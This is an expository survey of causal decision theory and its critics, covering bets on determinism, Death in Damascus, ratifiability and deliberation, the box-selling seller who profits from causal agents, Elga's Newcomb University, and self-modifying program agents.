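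The drawback is that an agent can now bet on the past in a different way. Williamson and Sandgren describe a researcher who believes in determinism and is almost certain of H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular state. If she had acted differently, the past would have been different and H might have been false. By the same reasoning as before, she does no worse by denying H. Kment reaches a similar result by keeping Ahmed's payoffs and changing the proposition. In his version, the proposition is that the laws, applied to yesterday's *actual* state of the world, require the agent to keep her arm down. On this view, the laws don't vary with her choice, so the truth of the proposition doesn't either, and she takes the losing bet again.

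One might also say that Suzie's choice causes the ancient state of the world. Some philosophers define a cause as something an agent could use to bring about its effect, and on that definition her choice may count as a cause of the past. CDT then recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that every human act would then cause all its own causes, and doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation.

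Williamson and Sandgren propose accepting the impossibility. They let the agent consider *impossible worlds*, in which the past and the laws are exactly as they are and she nevertheless does something else. The rest of such a world needn't be absurd. A world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is impossible but otherwise much like ours, unlike a world in which every statement is true. The scientist can then imagine denying L while L stays true, see that she would be wrong, and endorse L. For readers who dislike impossible worlds, they suggest interpreting her bet as being about the actual world's laws, whatever the laws would have been if she had acted differently.

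Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also wants to keep both the past and the laws. He thinks it sounds true that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and that the universe would have started the same way. His theory uses causal models, and Schwarz illustrates it with a coin toss in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. The coin landed heads, but you hadn't bet on it. The model's only rule is that you win if you bet on heads and the coin lands heads. If we change "no bet" to "bet", leave the coin alone and apply the rule, we find that you would have won. This is much like forcing an act in a causal graph, which also requires no story about how the act came about.

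Keeping the past and the laws fixed doesn't help with Ahmed's first bet, though, because P is a fact about the past and the laws. The following table shows whether CDT gives the sensible answer to each bet, depending on what the agent supposes would be different:

| What would be different | Suzie's bet on P | Bet on the laws | Bet on a past state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws (small miracle) | No | No | Yes |
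| The past | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither (impossible world) | No | Yes | Yes |

Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the trouble goes beyond any one account of counterfactuals. A *suppositional* theory scores an act by how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are on the supposition that the agent performs it. CDT and EDT are both suppositional theories, but they use different kinds of supposition. Elga presents two cases, one of them a bet on the laws, and argues that no suppositional theory gives the answers he wants in both. Replying on behalf of CDT, Melissa Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor. She rejects Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist must approach both cases by counterfactually supposing each act, starting from the same probabilities.

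### Crossing out the impossible cells

A simpler response to Suzie's bet is to remove the two impossible outcomes from the table. Bet 1 then yields −$1 and Bet 2 yields +$1, so Bet 2 is clearly better. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't use this response. CDT weights the $10 prize by Suzie's probability for P, which is above zero while she is undecided, so removing the prize means abandoning the theory.

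Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, are willing to change the theory. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent knows would require breaking a law of nature.
2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.

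Suppose Simone is 99% sure of a claim about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, so under CDT she should accept. But she can't win the car without breaking a law of nature. If we exclude that outcome, the only possible result of betting is losing $10, so she refuses.

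When every cell is lawful, the selective theory agrees with CDT, so it still recommends taking both boxes from a fallible predictor. In the bet on source code, this makes the recommendation change abruptly once the hardware can fail. If it can't fail, the agent excludes the mismatched cells, takes Bet 2 and wins $1. If the motors jam once in a billion tries, the mismatched cells are lawful, so the agent counts them at full weight and takes Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson first state the rule for agents who are certain which outcomes would break a law, then consider relaxing that requirement. But the agent in this example is already certain that a jam would be lawful, and needs a way to account for how rare jams are.

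Kment's theory shifts more gradually between CDT and EDT, depending on how likely it is that facts unaffected by the agent's decision already determine her act. The agent evaluates her options with EDT on the assumption that they do and with CDT on the assumption that they don't, then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each assumption.

For Suzie's bet, let w be the probability that unaffected facts determine her choice, and assume that it is the same for both bets. If they do, EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1. If they don't, P is false, and CDT values the bets at −$1 and −$10. The averages are

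Bet 1: −1

Bet 2: w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−10) = 11w − 10

Bet 2 is better when w is greater than 9/11 (about 82%). A one-in-a-billion doubt about determinism makes almost no difference. Kment's theory also disagrees with CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, so he has to restrict the principle that one should always choose an act that does better in every column.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

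These repairs keep the idea that an agent compares what would happen if she acted in different ways. Another criticism concerns the word "intervention". Meek and Glymour proposed that agents use conditional probabilities, as in EDT, but condition on an intervention that brings about the act instead of on the act. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, replies that an intervention in this technical sense is a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes, and that an agent can have a real choice when no such cause exists.

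Schwarz describes a Newcomb problem in which the agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it can't observe her disposition perfectly. Nothing independent of her disposition could make her take one box. Schwarz thinks she still has a decision to make, as a robot does. In his view, a theory useful for programming robots shouldn't assume they have a kind of freedom that almost nobody believes they have.

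Even when an action has independent causes, they may be the wrong ones for evaluating it. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them, and it would be odd for her to choose by asking what would follow if her muscles twitched.

Schwarz takes a third problem from an earlier paper by Reuben Stern. An agent is unsure which of two causal hypotheses is true, and gives each a probability of 50%. On the first, an intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9. On the second, each has probability 0.1. On both hypotheses the two are independent, so the intervention does nothing to bring about the outcome. But learning that the intervention has happened raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and the probability of the good outcome rises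 from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An agent who conditions on interventions would therefore pursue a correlation that her act does not produce. Stern fixes this by calculating separately for each causal hypothesis and averaging the results, weighting them by the probabilities the agent gave the hypotheses before supposing any act. Schwarz points out that this is nearly Lewis's version of CDT. If the hypotheses also specify facts such as what is already in the boxes, one can condition on the ordinary act within each hypothesis and drop interventions.

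In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives probability zero to taking the $10 under every hypothesis, so conditioning on taking the $10 requires dividing by zero. The agent can avoid this only if each hypothesis directly specifies how much the agent would get by taking each bill, as Lewis's hypotheses do.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern defends treating choices as interventions. Stern argues that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, which are choices that the other factors in the problem don't cause. So a deliberating agent has to represent her choice as independent of those factors, even if it isn't.

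Stern finds that treating a choice as an intervention isn't enough when the agent has evidence about the choice's results. In one example, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down the door. A householder's infallible crystal ball shows that her door will be down tomorrow. If she kicks it down herself, which would leave her with a sore foot, the kick explains the broken door and the probability that she is burgled falls to one in a thousand. Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't remove this correlation between kicking and avoiding a burglary, although the kick has no influence on which house the burglar picks. Stern therefore has her treat the broken door as the result of an outside intervention too. To justify this, he draws on Frank Ramsey's idea that people who are deliberating treat their choices as irrelevant to anything they regard as settled.

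Ramsey's idea explains why an agent at the table may ignore what it knows about its code while it works out how much it would get by taking each bill. It is much less convincing as advice to Suzie. She is betting on whether the past determines her choice, and she is certain that it does, yet she has to treat that choice as irrelevant to the past. The program that bets on its own source code has even less reason to treat its choice as independent of that code, because the bookmaker will read the code to settle the bet.

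## When the answer changes with what the agent expects to do

In the bonus example and the bet on source code, the causal agent's beliefs about what it would output made no difference, because one act was better by the same amount in every column. A small change to the bonus makes those beliefs matter. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code and puts the extra $20 under whichever bill it forecasts the agent will leave on the table. If the agent expects to take the $10, it thinks the $20 is under the $5 bill, so it compares 5 + 20 = $25 with $10 and prefers the $5. If it expects to take the $5, it compares $5 with 10 + 20 = $30 and prefers the $10. Whichever bill the agent expects to take, it calculates that taking the other would be better. But no program with working hardware collects the $20, so the best any program can do is output 10 and get $10.

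### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example of this instability in 1978, using an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

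Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book based on perfect forecasts of where people will be. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with loved ones than traveling.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
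| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let p be her probability that the book says Damascus. Her act doesn't change what is in the book, so p stays fixed when she forces each act:

EU(do(stay)) = 1,000,000(1 − p)

EU(do(flee)) = 1,000,000p − 1,000

If she is sure she will stay, she is sure that the book says Damascus, so p is 1. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing $999,000, so she should flee. If she is sure she will flee, p is 0. Staying is then worth $1,000,000 and fleeing −$1,000, so she should stay. Each expectation leads her to do the opposite of what she expected, unlike the evidential agent's expectations in the cosmic ray problem.

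In fact she dies in either city, and staying saves her $1,000. An evidential decision theorist knows she will die whatever she does, so she stays.

### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

Causal decision theorists have tried to stop this back-and-forth. One idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who proposed that agents make *ratifiable* choices. In the causal version of his idea, an option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility assuming the agent chooses it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither staying nor fleeing is.

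Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, and James Joyce, in a 2012 paper, instead let the agent keep deliberating until her beliefs stop changing. They use a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, in which the agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better than average. Here is how this might go for the agent in Damascus:

1. She starts out 90% confident that she will stay, so she is 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000.
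2. Fleeing looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. Suppose her confidence in staying falls to 70%. Staying is now worth $300,000 and fleeing $699,000, so it keeps falling.
3. Suppose it drops too far, to 40%. Staying is now worth $600,000 and fleeing $399,000, so her confidence in staying rises again.
4. Her beliefs settle when the two acts are equally good, which happens when 1,000,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 1,000, so p = 0.5005.

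She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% that she will flee. She values each act at $499,500, so she can pick either one. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) explains that her beliefs will settle if they change continuously. If they change in jumps, they may swing back and forth, but they still settle if the swings shrink in a suitable way.

All this is needed because her leaning towards one city is evidence about where Death will be. Under Joyce's principle of Full Information, she must not act until her assessments take account of all the relevant evidence that is freely available to her. Armendt uses a similar idea to answer Andy Egan's well-known objection to CDT. In Egan's example, Mary is considering shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks she would probably hit, but most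 people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. If she thinks she has a 70% chance of hitting, shooting is worth 4, so CDT endorses it. Egan thinks shooting would be irrational. Armendt replies that once Mary expects to shoot, she should also expect to miss. If her chance of hitting falls to 30%, shooting is worth −4, and CDT endorses not shooting.

Once the agent in Damascus has picked a city, she will expect to find Death there and wish she had picked the other one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius counts this regret against her choice, but Joyce doesn't. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utilities in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

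With more than two options, the result can depend on how quickly the agent's beliefs change. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she can take one of three boxes, and a demon has filled them according to its forecast:

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green box | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent box | £100 | £100 | £100 |

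If she thinks the three forecasts are equally likely, the red box is worth £103.33 and the others £100 each. If she jumps to certainty that she will take the red box, the green box looks best, and if she then becomes certain she will take the green box, the transparent box looks best. Once she is certain she will take the transparent box, all three are worth £100, so she has no reason to change her mind. But if she shifts her confidence a little at a time, the transparent box is always worth less than the average of her options, so she gradually rules it out. She ends up two-thirds confident that she will take red and one-third confident that she will take green, and values each at £110. The remedy therefore needs a rule for how beliefs change as well as a rule for when to stop.

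Schwarz doubts that deliberation avoids the problem. He imagines a case in which Death's forecasts are only 60% accurate, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the agent immediately if the agent ends up unsure what she will do. It seems better for the agent to commit to one city than to deliberate until she is unsure, although neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should also cover cases with no ratifiable option.

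Gallow and David Barnett proposed comparing *how far* each option falls short of being ratifiable. For each act, the agent assumes that she will choose it, then subtracts the alternative's value from the act's value. In Damascus, this gives $0 − $999,000 = −$999,000 for staying and −$1,000 − $1,000,000 = −$1,001,000 for fleeing. Staying falls short by less, so she stays, which is sensible. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other.

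### Refusing a random coin

An agent whose beliefs have settled still has to decide between two acts that she values equally. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest offering her a truly random coin for $1. If she chooses the city by flipping the coin, Death can't predict where she will be, so she has a 50% chance of surviving, whereas without the coin she is certain to die.

She refuses. When she imagines using the coin, she expects to survive half the time and to pay for the journey half the time:

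0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499

This is $1 less than the $499,500 at which she values simply staying or simply fleeing. (Yudkowsky and Soares use $500,500 as the value of a coin toss, which fits if staying counts as a $1,000 gain instead of fleeing counting as a $1,000 cost.)

| | Value when she forces the act | Average result for agents who do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $499,500 | $0 |
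| Flee | $499,500 | −$1,000 |
| Buy the coin | $499,499 | $499,499 |

Stopping earlier wouldn't help. Ignoring its price, the coin is worth the average of the two forced acts, whatever p is. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so one of the acts always looks at least as good to her as a free coin, and the coin is never worth even $1 to her.

The agent knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so she believes she has no chance of survival without the coin. But when she evaluates an act by forcing it, she holds Death's location fixed and so treats it as independent of her own. She then acts as if she had about a 50% chance of survival without the coin, the same chance the coin would give her.

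The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* describes another odd purchase, which Yudkowsky raised in conversation with Joyce. As part of her choice between cities, the agent can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She values the ticket at about 0.5 × $11 − $1 = $4.50, so she buys it and loses her dollar.

Some causal decision theorists have welcomed the option of letting a coin decide. This is ratifiable if fleeing and the coin are both free and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Assuming that she uses the coin, the agent has no reason to think Death is more likely to be in one city than in the other, so she can't do better by going straight to either. If the coin costs $1, using it is no longer ratifiable, because she would expect to save the dollar, at no extra risk, by choosing a city herself.

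### A seller who profits

Few people meet Death in a market, but a dishonest trader could set up a similar problem for profit. In an example by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast his choice and put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her forecast is 75% accurate, and he can't randomise in a way that she can't predict. After subtracting the price, he faces these results:

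| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities for the three forecasts, which add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless the seller forecast that he would buy it, so its probability of being full is p₂ + p₀. For box 2, the probability is p₁ + p₀. Together these come to

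p₁ + p₂ + 2p₀ = 1 + p₀

This is at least 1, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. A causal decision theorist holds the forecast fixed, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys a box.

But the box he buys is full only when the forecast is wrong, which happens 25% of the time. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the seller profits. Once he has paid, he agrees with her about the box's value and regrets his choice. An evidential decision theorist uses the 25% probability from the start and buys nothing.

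A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor left her with poor options. The buyer, however, could have walked away without losing anything. The cases also differ in practice, because the seller makes money from causal decision theorists and so has a reason to look for them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. He treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept all his money.

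### Trying to avoid the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller can profit even from a causal decision theorist who is hard to predict, because the seller's forecasts only have to be slightly better than chance. If she is 60% accurate, she can put $2.20 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer then expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.20 − 1 = $0.10 from one of the boxes, but loses $0.12 on average. People are often predictable enough for this. One online program looks for patterns in people's moves to play rock-paper-scissors against them, and over 2.2 million rounds it had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can forecast its choice perfectly.

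Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. But under CDT he never has a reason to prefer tossing it, since one of the boxes always looks at least as good as a random choice. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose money, so he would choose a box himself, as before.

Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help him either. If he assumes that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he assumes that he will buy neither, he expects both to be full and wants to buy one. If he deliberates until his beliefs settle, he ends up 50% confident that each box is full, and he still values each at $0.50 more than its price.

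He could instead follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, since buying nothing on Tuesday is a cheaper way to avoid the sale. This prevents the certain loss, but not the average loss when there is only one decision. It can also make his choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a predictor scans him on Friday for a Newcomb problem on Saturday. If he had an unrelated decision on Thursday, such as whether to eat a peppermint, his planning would start before the scan and he would take one box, whereas he would take both if he had no earlier decision.

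### When the evidence doesn't support a number

The derivation of the $0.50 assumes that the buyer assigns exact probabilities to the forecasts. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that the buyer shouldn't do so in problems like this. For example, if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems unreasonable to assign an exact probability to the next item being toothpaste. Borchert calls such evidence *unspecific*.

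His main target is the Frustrater, a problem by Spencer and Ian Wells, though he thinks his argument also applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's similar case of the seller. The agent can take a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater, a reliable predictor, forecast that she would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it forecast the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever probabilities she gives the forecasts, the expected values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box usually get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40.

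Borchert agrees that the agent may know how reliable the Frustrater is, for example from a long record of its forecasts. She then knows how likely each forecast is *given* her choice, but to apply CDT she needs the probability of each forecast without assuming a choice. If her evidence doesn't support such a probability, she can't use CDT to calculate the value of either box, so CDT doesn't rule out the envelope.

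An obvious response is that CDT would rule out the envelope whichever probabilities she adopted. Borchert replies that no *single* box beats the envelope under every set of probabilities. Similarly, someone choosing between $90 for certain, a bet that pays $100 on heads and a bet that pays $100 on tails can sensibly take the $90, even though one of the bets will pay more however the coin lands.

She could also work out the probabilities from her beliefs about what she will do. Borchert objects that this makes the case for an act depend on how likely she is to do it. Joyce thinks such beliefs can be legitimate evidence about where the money is.

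A causal decision theorist who accepts Borchert's argument needs another rule for these cases. The agent could find each option's lowest expected value across all the sets of probabilities her evidence allows, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The envelope's lowest value is $40 and a box's could be as low as $0, so she would take the envelope. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the same rule and note that their buyer would refuse both boxes under it, while an agent in Newcomb's problem would still take both. Borchert acknowledges that the rule can lead an agent to refuse useful information.

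He challenges critics to find a case in which exact probabilities are justified and stable and the safe option is still clearly best. One such case might be a buyer whose program breaks ties with a pseudorandom number that the seller can predict 75% of the time. The buyer has records of 10,000 sales to other copies of the program, in which the seller forecast each box half the time. These records seem to justify a probability of 50% for each forecast, without relying on what this buyer expects to do. The probabilities are also stable, because the buyer doesn't lean towards either box until the number arrives. The buyer values each box at $0.50 more than its price, but the other copies lost an average of $0.25 per sale.

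Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* combines deliberation with risk aversion, using Lara Buchak's theory. In that theory, an agent can give the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability. If she squares that probability, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25, so she prefers the $40 envelope. By the same calculation, the seller's boxes are worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so she would refuse them.

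Oesterheld and Conitzer's example assumes a buyer who doesn't mind risk, but a more accurate seller could also exploit a cautious buyer. If she predicts correctly 90% of the time, she can put $5 in each box she fills. He values a box at −1 + 0.25 × 5 = $0.25, so he buys one and loses 50 cents on average.

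## Judging whether the causal answer is wrong

The twin who defects, the agent who takes the $10 and misses the bonus, and the seller's customer all end up with less money than agents who choose differently. Causal decision theorists know this, but many still think their theory gives the right advice. They argue for two-boxing without using probabilities, and they explain why good advice can leave someone poorer.

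### The dominance argument

One act *dominates* another if it has a better result in every state of the world. Under the principle of dominance, an agent should choose the dominating act, provided that nothing the agent does affects which state is real. In the bonus example, the arm can't change what Bonus returns, and taking the $10 is better by $5 with or without the bonus, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely the bonus is.

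The proviso is essential. Without it, the principle would support the student who saw no point in studying for his exam.

A critic might try to escape the argument by describing the states differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Newcomb's problem with one column for a correct forecast and one for a mistaken forecast:

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
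| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates the other in this table, and the proviso fails because the agent affects which column she is in. If the million is in the box, taking one box makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. The proviso holds for the original table, so causal decision theorists apply dominance there. Howard Sobel argued that a perfect predictor doesn't change this. With such a predictor, an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she could still have had $1,000 more.

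Dominance doesn't apply to every case in which causal agents lose money. In Damascus neither city is better in both columns, and neither of the seller's boxes is better in all three columns, so in both cases a causal decision theorist has to defend the expected-utility calculation itself. In Suzie's bet on the past, Bet 1 is better in both columns, yet the causal decision theorists whom Ahmed asked wanted to take Bet 2. Anyone who relies on dominance in Newcomb's problem has to explain why it doesn't also settle Suzie's choice.

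### Why causal agents are not rich

One-boxers ask why they have all the money if taking both boxes is rational. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", since the choice comes after the reward and doesn't cause it.

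Suppose the predictor is right about both agents:

| | Could have taken | Took |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two-boxer took the larger of the amounts open to her, and the one-boxer took the smaller. On this view, comparing their winnings is like comparing a careful shopper with a careless one who was given a $100 voucher at the door. The careless shopper may well go home with more, but that isn't a reason to shop carelessly. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a similar answer to Joyce, who held that an agent is no less rational for being in a situation that punishes people with rational predispositions.

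*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. But to connect rational choice with wealth in this way, she has to adopt a new version of causal decision theory.

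One weakness of the voucher comparison is that shops don't usually hand out vouchers according to how carefully people are about to shop, while Newcomb's predictor does something close to that. The two-boxer's opportunities were poor because her decision procedure outputs "both boxes". A causal decision theorist treats those opportunities as part of her situation, while a critic treats them as a result of how she decides. Comparing bank balances can't show who is right, and Lewis himself didn't think the objection settled the dispute.

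### Newcomb University

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a short play, makes things awkward for both sides. A donor called Neutra is touring a research building with Professor Causey, who keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocks. Causey explains that each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether that person will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it runs program A, and otherwise program B:

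| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Don't touch | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |
| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |

Touching an outlet dominates not touching it, so Causey touches every outlet to reduce the shocks he gets. The scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Others, including children and first-year students, walk past the outlets unharmed.

A week later Neutra meets Professor Evidentia, who follows evidential decision theory and wants to spare Neutra pain. Evidentia takes out a stun gun. Last week a machine predicted whether she would fire it today. The machine left Neutra alone if it predicted that Evidentia would fire, and otherwise gave Neutra twenty shocks, each as painful as one from the stun gun. Given that Evidentia fires, Neutra's total is almost certainly one shock, and given that she doesn't, it is almost certainly twenty. So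 Evidentia prepares to fire.

Neutra remembers whether she received any shocks last week and tries to tell Evidentia. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew the answer, whatever it was, she would see no point in firing. The machine would have predicted that she wouldn't fire, which would be evidence of the twenty shocks. Then an administrator announces that the machine scanned Neutra by mistake, and that Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. By Evidentia's reasoning, Neutra ought to fire, but Evidentia knows whether she herself was shocked last week, and she hopes Neutra won't fire.

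Neutra concludes that both professors are irrational. They reply that their problems differ only in surface details, so anyone who condemns Causey for touching the outlets should approve of Evidentia's stun gun.

Elga lists several causal replies on Causey's behalf. One, from Lewis, is that every outcome open to Causey involved a shock, and he chose the milder one. Another is that Causey would be better off becoming someone who leaves outlets alone, or working in a different building, but his failure to do so is no objection to his theory. A third is that readers can't help picturing an ordinary outlet.

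Invented numbers show how much the third reply can explain. Suppose an ordinary shock has a value of −10, the worse shock −11, and the melody 1. Touching one of the special outlets gains 1 under either program, and touching an ordinary outlet loses 10. If Causey thinks the outlet is ordinary with probability u, he should touch it only if 1 − u is greater than 10u, which means u is below about 9%. A reader with slightly more doubt would find him foolish without rejecting CDT. Evidentia is harder to excuse this way. If her machine is a perfect predictor with probability 1 − u and otherwise just a smoke detector, firing prevents 19 shocks in the first case and adds one in the second, so she should fire unless u is above 95%.

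Elga thinks anyone who defends either theory must also explain why the opposite answer feels so tempting, but he doesn't conclude that both theories are false.

### The best act and the best program

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the question of which bill the arm should take, given the agent's code, with the question of which code would be best for the agent to have.

CDT can answer the second question as well, by treating the choice of program as the act. Suppose an engineer is about to install the agent's code, and Bonus will run that code tomorrow. The output is now downstream of her act, and so is the bonus:

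EU(do(install "return 5")) = 5 + 20 = 25

EU(do(install "return 10")) = 10 + 0 = 10

An engineer who follows CDT and a critic of CDT would both install "return 5". They disagree only about what the arm should do once the code is in place and Bonus has a copy of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reconciliation in which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, two-boxing is *conditionally* rational, meaning it is the best response to the circumstances, including any earlier failure to prepare for them.

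The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), generalises the idea as "Global CDT", which applies causal reasoning to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. He compares it to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate plays badly and does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person she is.

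Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows their own proposal, functional decision theory, which asks which output of one's decision procedure would have the best result. They think it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the facts. If his daughter might have a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, he would hope that she follows evidential decision theory, because that would be good news about her genes. If he knew that she didn't have the gene, he would rather she followed causal decision theory and enjoyed smoking. But he wouldn't conclude that the correct theory changes with what he knows.

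His reply shows that a theory isn't necessarily correct just because one would want someone else to hold it. The reply doesn't help a programmer, who has to write a single program and can't give it a good disposition without also giving it the acts that go with that disposition.

### Rewriting the code before and after copying

An agent that can edit its own code might not need a programmer to look after it. If a causal agent sees that its way of choosing is about to cost it money, it can change that way of choosing. Soares and Fallenstein test this reply on their Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, with the following timeline:

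1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite its code.
4. The copies play each other.

At step 1, the agent knows that any change will carry over to its copy. If it leaves its code alone, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends that the agent rewrite itself to stop following CDT.

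If the agent misses that chance, then at step 3 it can no longer affect the other copy's code, so CDT favours defecting, as it does in the game itself. The agent doesn't rewrite itself, the other copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. The agent wants the same thing at both steps, and the only difference is what its action can affect.

Soares and Fallenstein work out that a causal agent able to choose any decision procedure would turn itself into an agent that always does what would have been best according to causal counterfactuals evaluated at the moment of the change. The new agent does well against any predictor that examines it after that moment, but as badly as before against one that already has its old code. With the two bills, the causal agent would rewrite itself to return 5 and get $25 if Bonus were going to copy its code tomorrow. If Bonus copied the code yesterday, it would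 not rewrite itself and would get $10.

Critics of CDT sometimes unfairly let only the rival agent commit in advance. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion about hiring someone who might steal from the house, a commenter pointed out that his opponent had ruled out any earlier mental act by which a causal agent could bind itself not to steal, but had allowed "decide to follow FDT", which is itself such an act. If both agents may commit in advance, the causal agent becomes trustworthy too, as long as it commits before the employer forms an opinion.

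### Blackmail and the choice of a policy

Timing matters most when the predictor is hostile. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy program that trades on the stock market, and a researcher who obtains its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the program can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher deploys the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay.

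A causal agent that finds the virus on the market pays $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can see in the agent's code that it will pay, so she deploys the virus. She would not deploy it if the agent were certain to refuse.

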